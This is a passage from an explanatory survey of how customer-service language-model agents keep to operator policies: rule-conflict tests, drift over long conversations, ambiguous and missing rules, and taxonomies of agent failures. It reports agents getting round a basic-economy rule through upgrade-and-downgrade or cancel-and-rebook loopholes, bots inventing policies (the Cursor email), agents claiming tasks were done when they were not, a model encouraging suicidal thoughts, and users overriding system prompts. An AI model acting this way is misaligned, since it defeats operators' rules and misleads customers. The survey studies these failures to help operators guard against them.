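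The kind of rule made a large difference. Models followed limits on topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but limits on which tools they could use only 71.0% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one tool in 89.5% of cases and a ban on all tools in 53.2%. Operators can enforce such bans in code, but it is harder to write code that makes an agent include a required fact. When users asked models to leave out details that the system prompt told them to keep, the models kept them in only 68.7% of cases. For example, an airline's agent might leave out the cancellation fee when a customer asks for a short summary of a booking.

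Few customers ask an agent outright to break a rule. A woman whose father is having surgery may not know the rule for basic economy tickets. McCauley and colleagues therefore compared direct requests to break a rule with ordinary-looking requests that the model could not fulfill without breaking it. In one case, the system prompt banned the word "example" and the user asked for "a couple of examples". Models followed the rule 85.8% of the time when the request was direct and 83.1% when it was indirect. The gap is small, and some models showed the opposite pattern, but a test made up only of direct requests would probably slightly overstate how often models follow their rules.

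Stronger wording helped much more. Models followed a plainly stated rule in 78.3% of direct conflicts, and in 93.2% when the system prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override it. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the figure to 85.0%, but the test then failed any reply without the scripted words, even if it followed the original rule.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which models responded more to signs of social authority, such as expertise, than to the formal priority of instructions. An agent might therefore be more likely to break a rule for a customer who mentions being a travel lawyer. Models that grade conversations have a related weakness. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), most of them did significantly worse than random guessing on a set of instructions where the user and the system prompt frequently conflicted. They often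 preferred replies that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt.

### Does the system prompt fade?

All these conflict tests were short. In a long conversation the rules may also lose influence, and Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024, usually called *attention decay*. To choose its next token, a model gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes to the calculation. The weights come from the same kind of formula as the token probabilities:

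wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Here sⱼ is the relevance score of token j, and the sum runs over everything in the context. Because the weights add up to 1, any weight on new messages leaves less for the system prompt. Suppose the system prompt has 1,000 tokens and all tokens score equally. After 1,000 tokens of conversation, the system prompt has half of the weight, and after 19,000 it has 5%. Real scores are far from equal, and a model can learn to give instructions high ones. The hypothesis is that the system prompt's share still shrinks, and that this moves the agent's behaviour away from its instructions.

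Kenneth Li's team found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026). Li's team also proposed a remedy called split-softmax, which reserves a minimum share of attention for the system prompt.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that the drift appeared in conversations that LLaMA-2-70B, now a very old model, held with itself. When Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate for up to 20 turns, the conversations ended in a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When they paired different models, each moved towards the other's style. Some of the drift in such experiments may therefore come from the conversation partner, which makes the cause hard to identify.

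Other experiments show more directly that models follow rules less well as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which Kutomanov summarises, models had to keep to constraints from real conversations for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last with one constraint, and by more than 38% with several at once, so the number of constraints and the length of the conversation seem to worsen each other's effects. Replacing a constraint midway brought accuracy back to its initial level, though it then declined faster. This recovery is consistent with attention decay, since the new constraint is closer to the end of the text. But long conversations also bring new topics and requests, which could lower accuracy without any loss of attention.

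Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, tried to separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content. They collected 57 long work sessions between people and coding agents, copied each session at several points, and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model without this history tends to answer that it has no preferences, while after hours of debugging it may say Python. A second model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). As a control, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length.

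On one very long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text than after the filler. Across all 57 sessions, the drop was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. Unrelated coding sessions had about the same effect as the agent's own. If length alone diluted the instructions, the filler should have lowered scores as much as the real text did, and the drop should have grown as the session went on.

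The experiment does not rule out attention decay, though, because text of equal length need not get equal attention, and a model may largely ignore filler. Ding and colleagues also measured mainly how the models talked about themselves, rather than whether they followed an operator's policy. The size of the effect also depends on the scorer. Five judging models disagreed even on whether the average shift was positive or negative, though they agreed better on which models drifted most. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

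### Drifting away from the default, and back to it

Drift can also show up in a model's internal activity. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer 240 questions, first as themselves and then in 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. During each answer they recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one of its layers to the next. The axis is the difference between two averages:

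v = (average activations as itself) − (average activations in a role)

A new reply's position on the axis is the dot product ⟨h, v⟩ of its average activations h and the axis vector v, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its usual one as an assistant, and a low value means it looks more like the state of a model playing a character.

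The researchers then had other models play the user in 100 conversations each about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Conversations about coding and writing barely moved the models from their usual position. Those about emotional problems and the nature of AI moved them a long way towards the role-playing end, with all three models and all three simulated users. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

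The experiment shows that some conversations can pull a model away from the default character its developer trained into it. It does not show that an operator's rules fade, because none of the models had a system prompt in these conversations. The models also did not drift steadily. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Most requests to an airline are bounded tasks, like the coding conversations, but a conversation with a bereaved customer who wants to talk is closer to the therapy ones.

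Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, found drift in the opposite direction. They used system prompts to assign seven models the roles of fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. Over time, the models behaved more like versions of themselves that had never received a role. The models in character were at first more willing than usual to answer harmful requests, but they refused more of them as the conversation went on. In conversations about the character's life, they also began to refuse more harmless requests. No conversation exceeded a model's maximum length, so the model still had its instructions throughout.

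These results are compatible because the models did not start in the same character. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the models began in their default character, and emotional or philosophical conversations drew them away from it. In the other experiment, the system prompt had moved the models away from their default character, and they drifted back towards it.

A customer-service agent has the default character of an assistant, plus a name, a tone and a policy from the operator. It can drift away from the default character or back toward it. Drifting back would make it more like a general-purpose assistant, which refuses to help with crimes but has no default rule against changing a basic economy ticket. Such an agent could do better on a standard safety test while breaking more of the operator's rules. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the similar example of a tutor that should teach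 by asking questions but gradually starts giving answers. They also found that models lost their assigned characters faster when users brought practical tasks, as customers mostly do, than when users chatted about the character.

### Summaries and reminders

Software for long conversations often replaces the older part of the history with a summary, which should reduce drift if length causes it. Across the 169 such summaries in Ding and colleagues' sessions, however, drift changed by an average of only 0.03 points from before a summary to after it. A summary may keep enough of the content that caused the drift for it to continue.

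A reminder worked much better. The researchers inserted a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens before the question, stating that the model was an AI assistant without preferences and giving an example of the required output format. Scores rose close to the maximum for nearly all models. The size of this gain is unsurprising, because the reminder almost dictates the answer to a question about favourite languages. On four other output formats, the reminder improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no reminder of the assistant's identity did at least as well.

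Leins and colleagues compared different reminders in 1,200 conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judging models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms. Some conversations had reminders on a fixed schedule, and others only when the ratings had moved too far from their starting point.

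| What the model received | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to stay in the role | 22–27% |
| The full role description again | 35–38% |
| New instructions on the behaviour that had slipped | 87% |

Reminding the model only after drift appeared worked no better than reminding it on a schedule. The reminder's content mattered more than its timing. The most effective reminders came from a separate model, which compared the simulated student's recent behaviour with its starting level and wrote two to four sentences on what to correct. That model saw the same ratings that the researchers used to measure drift, which probably makes these reminders look more effective than they are. The task was also to play a student consistently, which is different from obeying a rule such as a refund policy.

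The simplest way to remind an agent of its rules is to repeat them near the end of the input. Kutomanov describes a test in which models received up to six formatting requirements over 20 turns. The share they followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last, partly because the requirements piled up. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised the share by 22 percentage points on average. An airline could instead have its software add only rule one to the conversation whenever a lookup returns a basic economy fare. The agent would then read the rule just before deciding whether to move the flight, although only a check in code could guarantee that it didn't move it.

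Lu and colleagues tested a remedy that works inside the model. Whenever the model's position on the axis falls below a chosen threshold τ, their method, called activation capping, pushes it back up:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the position is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes; otherwise the formula adds back any shortfall. In two of the models, the method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The harmful answers came from prompts designed to provoke them, so the benefit in ordinary conversations is less certain. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which an operator renting a closed model doesn't have.

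## What agents do when the rules are ambiguous, silent or open to a workaround

The rules don't settle every customer request. They clearly forbid an agent from changing a basic economy flight, but other requests fall under a rule with more than one reasonable reading, or under no rule at all. Sometimes the rules permit a series of steps that together achieve what one of them forbids. The agent still has to reply in these cases, so it makes a decision that the operator hasn't made.

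### Unclear rules

Amazon lets customers return most products within 30 days if they are in original or unused condition. Suppose a customer has opened a pair of headphones, tested them for two hours and packed them up again. An agent could count them as unused and refund the full price, deduct something for the opened box, or refuse the return. The text of the policy could support any of these decisions.

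*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents differ in such cases. The researchers had GPT-4.1 search Amazon's return policy for ambiguous clauses, and two experts checked the results. One clause requires attached tags, intact hygiene seals and the original packaging, but leaves open whether a missing tag rules out the return or only reduces the refund. GPT-4o mini then wrote return requests whose outcome depended on clauses like this. The researchers kept 40 requests and combined each with 10 customer personas, which gave 400 scenarios. Each of four models played the agent in every scenario. Each conversation ended in a full refund, a partial refund, a refund as a gift card, a refusal, a replacement, a handover to a human, or the customer giving up.

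All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% they reached four different ones. Four-way agreement is a demanding standard, so agreement between pairs is easier to interpret. On a sample of 98 scenarios, GPT-4.1 agreed with Qwen3.6-35B 41.7% of the time and with GPT-5 only 21.1% of the time. In the full experiment, 34% of conversations ended in a full refund, 18% in a refusal and 16% in a handover. Two outcomes drawn at random from that experiment would match about 20% of the time, so GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed hardly more often than chance.

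The same model also decided differently from one run to the next. Borkakoty and colleagues ran each model three times on the 98 scenarios and counted how often two runs had the same outcome. The last column below comes from the full experiment, where a grading model scored how well the policy supported each final decision.

| Model | Two runs reach the same outcome | Policy support for the decision (1 to 5) |
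|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% | 3.81 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.7% | 2.70 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% | 3.78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 3.43 |

A more consistent model did not necessarily make better decisions. Two runs of GPT-5 usually ended differently, yet the grading model rated its decisions about as well supported as those of GPT-4.1, which was twice as consistent. This can happen when a policy is ambiguous, because there is a decent argument for several outcomes. An operator who reads transcripts one at a time and checks only whether each decision is defensible won't notice that two customers with the same headphones got different answers.

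Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, whose messages also changed between runs. The choice of requests matters more. Borkakoty and colleagues narrowed 60 candidate requests to 40 by asking a model to decide each one three times. They kept all 35 requests on which its answers differed, but only 5 of the others. They were bound to find a lot of disagreement because they had selected partly for it, so the 4.2% can't be used to estimate how often agents would disagree about ordinary returns.

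For a smaller airline version, the researchers did not select requests in this way. They took 50 tasks from the successor to Yao and colleagues' airline test and replaced the invented policy with one based on Ryanair's. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 still chose different outcomes in 47% of scenarios. GPT-4.1's three runs differed in 16 of 100 scenarios, and GPT-5's differed in 46, but merging outcome labels that meant nearly the same thing removed half of GPT-5's variation.

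People disagree about these cases too. For 10 of the retail requests, annotators marked every outcome that a service agent might plausibly choose. The requests had 4.1 plausible outcomes on average, and the annotators disagreed about at least one outcome for 9 of the 10. Borkakoty and colleagues conclude that people diverged as strongly as the models did. That comparison is loose, because the annotators listed possible outcomes while the models had to pick one. Two people with different lists might still have picked the same outcome. But the lists suggest that the policy text alone doesn't contain a right answer. To mark one of these decisions as unapproved, a grader has to find out what the operator would have wanted.

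### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

If the policy doesn't determine the outcome, other parts of the model's context can. Borkakoty and colleagues tested whether the customer's personality made a difference by comparing how far each conversation served the customer's goals with how far it served the company's interests. The balance tilted towards customers with high scores for neuroticism (a correlation of 0.109) or extraversion (0.077) and away from agreeable ones (−0.054), but these correlations are tiny. The study also used only ten personas, each with a fixed mix of traits, so one unusually persistent persona could produce what looks like an effect of neuroticism. The customer's gender made almost no difference, with agents refusing 17.6% of the women and 17.4% of the men.

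The agent's assigned manner had a clearer effect. The researchers wrote five descriptions of it, ranging from "direct" to "very helpful", and tested all four models with each. Every model refused most often when described as direct and least often when described as very helpful. As refusals fell, some models granted more refunds and others handed more cases to a human.

These descriptions covered more than tone. The direct agent had to decide strictly according to policy, while the very helpful one could bend small rules and make exceptions. The experiment therefore shows that a personality description can work as part of the refund policy, but not that a friendly voice alone makes an agent more generous. An operator who adds a line such as "always puts the customer first" to make the agent sound warmer may also be changing who gets a refund.

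### Rules that never existed

When the operator's instructions don't cover a question, the model still computes a score for every token, and the software still samples one. "I don't know, let me transfer you" is one of many replies this process can produce, and others may be more likely.

If a customer of the four-rule airline asks whether she can bring a cello into the cabin, rule four sends the question to a human. But the model was trained on a great deal of text, probably including many airline web pages about musical instruments, which nearly always give an answer. Its system prompt also states that it is writing on behalf of an airline. A sentence such as "You can buy an extra seat for your cello if you book it at least 48 hours before departure" therefore fits the context well, and it may be true of some other airline. The model picks "48 hours" in the same way as the rest of the sentence,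 so a reader can't tell from the reply whether the rule comes from the operator's policy or merely resembles other companies' policies.

The invented rule then becomes part of the conversation, like the guess about the March flight. If the customer goes on to ask about a guitar, the agent will probably apply its own 48-hour limit to that too. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls filling gaps this way confabulation, and notes that the result looks as authoritative to the customer as a real policy.

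Questions that begin with "why" are especially risky because they presuppose a reason. In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding tool, found that switching between devices logged them out. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that customers who asked about it got an email from "Sam", who described the logouts as expected behaviour under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email called one device per subscription "a core security feature". Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. Anysphere co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and told customers they could use as many machines as they liked. By then some had reported cancelling their subscriptions.

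A bug probably caused the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes a report that slow connections could trigger a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which operations finish, and that this created unwanted sessions. When Truell replied, the company was still investigating whether a recent security change had caused problems. So better help pages would not have given the bot the correct answer, because nobody had written it yet. The bot needed to recognise a possible fault and report it to the company. Its explanation made customers less likely to report the problem themselves, because those who believed it would think the logouts were intentional.

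Checks on the bot's tool calls would not have stopped the email, but a second model that compared the email with the company's written policies might have caught it.

An agent can also make a strange promise without inventing anything. The Drive describes a Canadian car dealership whose chatbot offered a customer named Giacomelli $27,162.79 for a BMW. That was the amount Giacomelli owed. The sales manager explained that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat it as the amount the dealership would pay. The remedy for this misreading of context is to label the figures properly, not to add a rule about offers. The dealership honoured the offer after a journalist called. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, a home-warranty company refused to honour its chatbot's agreement to pay $3,000 towards a new air conditioner, explaining that the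 AI had been running for only about a week and was confusing people.

### The Air Canada chatbot

Accounts of invented policies often mention Cursor together with Air Canada. Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule, that customers could not apply after travelling.

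Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction six days after the conversation. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". At the tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers rejected this argument and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

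Air Canada's chatbot was probably not a language model. Rivers notes in the ruling that the airline told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. An airline spokesperson later said the company had developed it before generative AI was available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. The law firm McMillan suggests in *A Word of Caution* that it may have matched keywords to scripted answers, one of which was wrong or out of date. PYMNTS nevertheless presents the case as an example of AI hallucination.

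If the spokesperson is right, the error was more like Olive's story about its mother than the Cursor email, because someone at the company had written the line and anyone who asked the same question in the same words would have received it. A tester could have found it by asking once, whereas a language model might invent a rule only one time in ten. The Moffatt case is therefore not evidence of how often language models make up policies.

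Rivers's decision shows that a company can be held responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer. In Rivers's view, a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, and customers need not check one part of the site against another. This reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot produced its words.

Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that whether a chatbot had authority to make a promise is only one of the relevant questions. It may also matter whether the customer reasonably relied on the promise, and whether the company has to look for other customers who received the same one. An operator that limits what its agent can do, but not what it can say, therefore leaves much of the risk in place.

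### The letter of a rule and its purpose

Agents can also behave in unapproved ways by reading the policy very closely. The airline's rules leave open whether a customer may upgrade a basic economy booking to change it, and Cao found that agents handle this gap differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how that model reasoned about it.

The model played an airline's agent in τ²-bench, the successor to Yao and colleagues' test. Customers with basic economy tickets asked to change their flights, and the benchmark expected the agent to refuse. Opus 4.5 instead found two ways to help:

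- It cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, on the grounds that this was not a "modification".
- It upgraded the booking to a higher cabin class, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights, which the policy allowed for every class except basic economy. It could then downgrade the booking again.

The model wrote out its reasoning before acting. In one conversation, it wrote "This is heartbreaking" about a customer who needed to reschedule after a death in the family. In another, it wrote "Wait—this could be a solution!", set out the upgrade and the change as two steps, and concluded that they would be within policy. Nobody had told it to look for such workarounds, and the behaviour persisted across several checkpoints.

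Anthropic thinks empathy for people in difficult circumstances drove the behaviour. The remark about the bereaved customer fits that explanation. However, the upgrade plan was a way to get an earlier or nonstop flight, which customers want for many reasons, so the model may look for a way round the rule even when the customer describes no hardship.

Anthropic gives a favourable and an unfavourable reading of the behaviour. In the favourable one, the agent read the policy carefully and found the customer a permitted solution. Many travellers would be grateful to a human employee who did the same. In the unfavourable one, the agent brought about the outcome the policy was meant to prevent. The rule stops working if every agent offers the workaround, and if only some do, the outcome depends on which agent a customer gets.

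The right reading depends on why the airline has the rule. Airlines presumably sell basic economy tickets cheaply because the buyers give up flexibility. A customer who pays the difference to upgrade and then changes her flight has bought that flexibility, and the airline may be quite happy with the sale. But if she then downgrades and gets the difference back, she has had the flexibility for free. Cancelling and rebooking on the day of purchase is also unobjectionable, since rule three gives every customer 24 hours to cancel for free. An agent can't draw these distinctions reliably unless the operator has written down what the rule is for.

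A simple check in code has the same weakness. A check that rejects changes to basic economy bookings would allow the second route, because the booking is no longer basic economy when the agent asks to change the flight. To block it, the programmer would have to anticipate this route and make the check look up the original fare.

The model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic tried a policy that explicitly stated the intent to prevent any path to modification, including indirect ones. The company advises operators to write precise policies, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one method of reaching it. An operator who bans the outcome doesn't need to list every workaround in advance. But such a ban can also be too broad. An agent that must prevent "any path" to a changed flight might refuse an ordinary cancellation because the customer mentions that she plans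 to book another flight.

### Discretion, handover or closer wording

Operators want agents to improvise sometimes. A language model is more useful than a decision tree largely because it can help a customer whose situation the script doesn't cover. Organisations give their human staff discretion for the same reason. Borkakoty and colleagues point out that organisations have also built safeguards around that discretion over decades, such as escalation procedures, audits and precedents, and that an agent may have the discretion without the safeguards.

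Improvisation is least risky when it doesn't commit the operator to anything. An airline's agent can safely put a rule into simpler words, offer condolences, or suggest an earlier connection that the customer's fare allows. Telling the customer what the policy is, or promising money, is much riskier because the customer may rely on either. A good test of an improvised reply is whether the operator would be content to give it to every customer in the same position.

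Even harmless-looking improvisation can embarrass a company. The University of Sydney article on Olive also describes a chatbot at DPD, a British parcel company. In January 2024 a customer who couldn't get help with a missing parcel asked it for a poem criticising DPD and then asked it to swear. It did both, the exchange went viral, and DPD disabled the chatbot. The poem contained no promises and cost nobody any money, but DPD would surely not have approved it.

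For questions that do affect money or rights, the operator can leave the decision to the agent, require a handover to a human, or write a clearer rule. An invented example shows how the costs compare. Suppose that customers ask the same unclear question n times a year, and that the operator would reject 30% of the agent's decisions, each at a cost of h dollars. A handover costs $8. Writing and testing a clearer rule costs $2,000, after which the operator would reject only 5% of decisions. The yearly costs are:

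- discretion: 0.30 × n × h
- handover: 8 × n
- closer wording: 2,000 + 0.05 × n × h

| | 100 questions, $10 per bad decision | 100 questions, $50 per bad decision | 1,000 questions, $50 per bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | $300 | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Handover | $800 | $800 | $8,000 |
| Closer wording | $2,050 | $2,250 | $4,500 |

With these figures, the agent should decide when mistakes are cheap, and a human should decide when mistakes are expensive but the question is rare. A clearer rule pays for itself once the question is common enough, which is about 364 times a year if each bad decision costs $50.

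The example overstates the benefit of handovers because it assumes that the human always decides correctly. The annotators' disagreement over the retail requests suggests that two employees might well decide the same case differently. But a handover does leave the decision to someone the operator has authorised to make it. In the retail experiment, the grading model also rated agents' replies as closest, or nearly closest, to the policy in conversations that ended in a handover, and tended to rate them as further from it in conversations that ended in a refund. This may be partly because an agent that hands a case over has fewer chances to misstate the policy.

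A handover also requires the agent to notice that it has reached the limits of its instructions. In the Cursor case, an instruction to pass on any question that the policy doesn't cover might not have helped, because the bot replied as if a policy did cover the question. The models that Huang and colleagues tested similarly underestimated, in most cases, how much information was missing. Operators can reduce the problem by having ordinary software trigger the handover for known subjects, such as billing disputes or repeated reports of the same fault, but this doesn't work for subjects that nobody has listed.

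Modest evidence suggests that more precise wording helps. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave agents a definite rule for each ambiguity, the grading model's score for policy adherence rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. In a comparison on 80 scenarios, clarifications written as additional policy text scored better on average than a block of binding constraints in the agent's prompt. The researchers think this is because the constraints forced some models into decisions that contradicted their own reasoning. The scores measure how well a decision fits the policy, not whether the four models now gave the same customer the same answer.

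Each clarification also adds to a crowded prompt, so an operator that wrote a rule for every possible question would lose some compliance with the rules that matter most. The log of handovers can help the operator choose which rules to add, because it shows which questions the policy leaves open and how often customers ask them. If 400 people a year want to return headphones that they have tried on for an evening, the operator should probably define "unused". Rare questions, such as the one about the cello, can still go to a human.

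## Taxonomies of agent failures in conversation

An operator with a few hundred failed conversations needs a *taxonomy*, a list of failure classes with a definition of each, to work out which kinds of failure are most common and what to fix first. Misreadings, broken rules and invented policies form a rough taxonomy based on how the agent comes to depart from its script. Researchers have published many finer taxonomies since 2025, but these differ in what their classes describe.

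### From transcripts to a list

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in detail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Their taxonomy, MAST, covers teams of language-model agents that share a task such as writing a program. The annotators started without a list of failure types and read more than 150 transcripts from five such systems, briefly labelling each failure. They compared each new label with the existing ones, grouped related labels into classes, and stopped when more transcripts gave them nothing new, a point known as *saturation*.

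The number of failure types in a taxonomy depends on which labels annotators merge. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) followed explicit rules, merging labels that referred to the same mechanism and splitting failures that looked alike but differed in cause, telltale signs or remedy. For example, a flight change may fail because the agent sent the wrong booking number or because the airline's server was down. The customer sees the same error in both cases, but the repairs differ. Their final list has 65 types.

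The annotators then check whether different people apply the list in the same way. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of conversations as containing an invented rule. If they did so at random, they would agree on 82% of conversations (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because neither marked the conversation. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is only 0.67.

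When three of MAST's annotators first labelled five transcripts with the draft list, their agreement (kappa) was 0.24. They rewrote, split, merged and deleted classes until they agreed on those five. With the new list, kappa was 0.92 on five fresh transcripts and 0.84 on another five. The published figure of 0.88 is the mean of the last two rounds, so it seems to come from only ten transcripts. Kappa was 0.79 on two systems the annotators had not used to build the list.

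In Li and colleagues' study, agreement between annotators also started low, at about 0.3 to 0.4. In a later check, two people labelling independently reached 0.65 on failures from software projects and 0.72 on failures from research papers, which is respectable for 65 failure types. Annotators who reach high agreement have often spent hours settling the definitions together, about ten hours in MAST's case, so an operator's staff may agree less if they work only from the published definitions.

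Saturation is harder to judge than agreement. A class that makes up 1% of failures has a 13% chance of being absent from 200 randomly chosen failures (0.99^200). Saturation is therefore evidence only that any missing classes are rare. A rare class may still contain the most serious mistakes.

High agreement between annotators doesn't show that a taxonomy is complete, because two annotators who put an odd failure into the same ill-fitting class still agree. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a better test of completeness for a taxonomy they had built from 3,211 failed debates between agents. They asked people to describe what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates before showing them the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors people described fitted one of its fine-grained classes.

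### Earlier lists for chatbots

Dialogue researchers have classified errors since at least 1996, according to *CoPrUS* (2024). *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) compared three lists of error types for chatbots that make small talk. The first list came mainly from Grice's maxims, a theory that cooperative speakers are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The second came from clustering more than 1,500 written comments on chatbot errors, and the third combined the first two. Two experts labelled the same 599 faulty replies with each list. Their agreement, on a measure related to Cohen's kappa, was 0.186 for the first list, 0.362 for the second and 0.567 for the third.

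The combined list has 17 classes, including ignoring a question, contradicting oneself and changing the topic without reason. *ChatChecker* (2025) still uses it to test dialogue systems, but it suits an airline's agent poorly. The list classifies what a chatbot writes, so it has no class for a wrong action such as cancelling the wrong flight. Its class for wrong information covers only statements so clearly wrong that the reply is hard to interpret, but an invented refund rule usually sounds plausible. Higashinaka and colleagues had warned that a list based purely on data from existing systems might not cover the errors of future ones.

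### What the newer taxonomies classify

In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) studied 35 enterprise agents on the platform of their employer, Yellow.ai. They wanted to find and repair faults in system prompts automatically, so their four classes of failure describe how a conversation departs from the written procedure.

| Class | Example | Share of failures before repair |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped tool call | The agent goes ahead without checking the customer's identity | 34% |
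| Collapsed steps | The agent transfers the customer to a human without trying the self-service steps | 28% |
| Broken rule | The agent reveals the names of internal variables | 22% |
| Reordered steps | The agent asks why the customer is cancelling before checking whether she may | 16% |

These classes overlap, because an agent that jumps to the last step may also skip a tool call. Chaitanya and Gundakaram don't report how well annotators agreed on the classes. They generated their tests from the operators' written requirements, so the tests were unlikely to reveal failures that broke no requirement.

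Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, built a list of failure classes while testing one company's product with simulated customers. The list began with five known problems: invented information, leaked code, slow replies, lost context and routing to the wrong specialist. After the first ten test runs, Maiorano added five more: pursuing the wrong goal, generic answers, failed actions, failed research and "persona break". The list stopped growing after about 200 reviewed failures. Pursuing the wrong goal was the most common class, accounting for 31% of 224 failures. Most classes describe something a customer would notice, but a persona break means the simulated customer acted out of character, which is a fault in the test.

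MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- **Specification issues (41.8% of failures):** disobeying the task's requirements, disobeying the agent's role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and not recognising when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents (36.9%):** restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, wandering off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning.
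- **Task verification (21.3%):** stopping too early, checking the result incompletely or not at all, and checking it incorrectly.

Some of these modes require a team of agents, while others, such as not asking for clarification, can also occur when a single agent talks to a customer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to single agents that operate a computer. It drops disobedience to a role and redefines communication breakdowns as failures to carry information from one step to the next. An operator could similarly adapt the list to customer service, but would need to measure agreement again.

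Another approach is to classify each failed run only by its cause. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every failure in a failed run, then classified the run by the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. On 30 runs, three annotators reached an average kappa of 0.89. Annotation is slow, taking about 20 minutes for each customer-service transcript.

The researchers labelled 39 failed conversations from the simulated shop of Yao and colleagues, with GPT-4o as the agent. Thirteen failed because information from the customer was missing, 8 because the agent didn't follow its instructions or plan, 8 because it misread a tool's output, and 6 because it misunderstood the customer's goal. Only one failed because of invented information. The other classes of failure are invalid tool calls, requests that no tool supports, blocks by safety guardrails, and system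 faults.

In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues instead ask which ability the agent lacked. They analysed around 10,000 runs of seven models on four benchmarks, including the successor to the airline test, and sorted the failures into three types: action-plan, monitoring and outcome-evaluation. To help improve how developers train models, they linked each type to skills such as tracking the conversation's state, correcting one's own mistakes and following policy. But the missing ability is harder to observe than the failure. An agent that changes a basic economy ticket may have lost track of the fare or disregarded the rule against changing it, and the transcript may not show which.

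Evaluating outcomes matters particularly in customer service because an agent may tell the customer that everything is settled when it isn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined public results from eight model families on that successor test and classed 45% of 393 airline failures as such false successes, compared with only 3% of failures in the test's telecom tasks. One company's mix of failures therefore may not resemble another's.

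In April 2025, Microsoft published a taxonomy organised by harm. Security failures compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures often harm users or society. The taxonomy also separates failures unique to agents from older ones, such as bias and invented information, that matter more in agents. Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's systems before others do, drew up the list from its own tests and refined it through interviews with people inside and outside the company.

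Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the June 2026 revision, which added seven classes of failure. Nearly all concern attacks, such as malicious plugins and instructions hidden in images. The exception most relevant to ordinary conversations is disclosure of how the system works, because agents often revealed this when testers simply asked.

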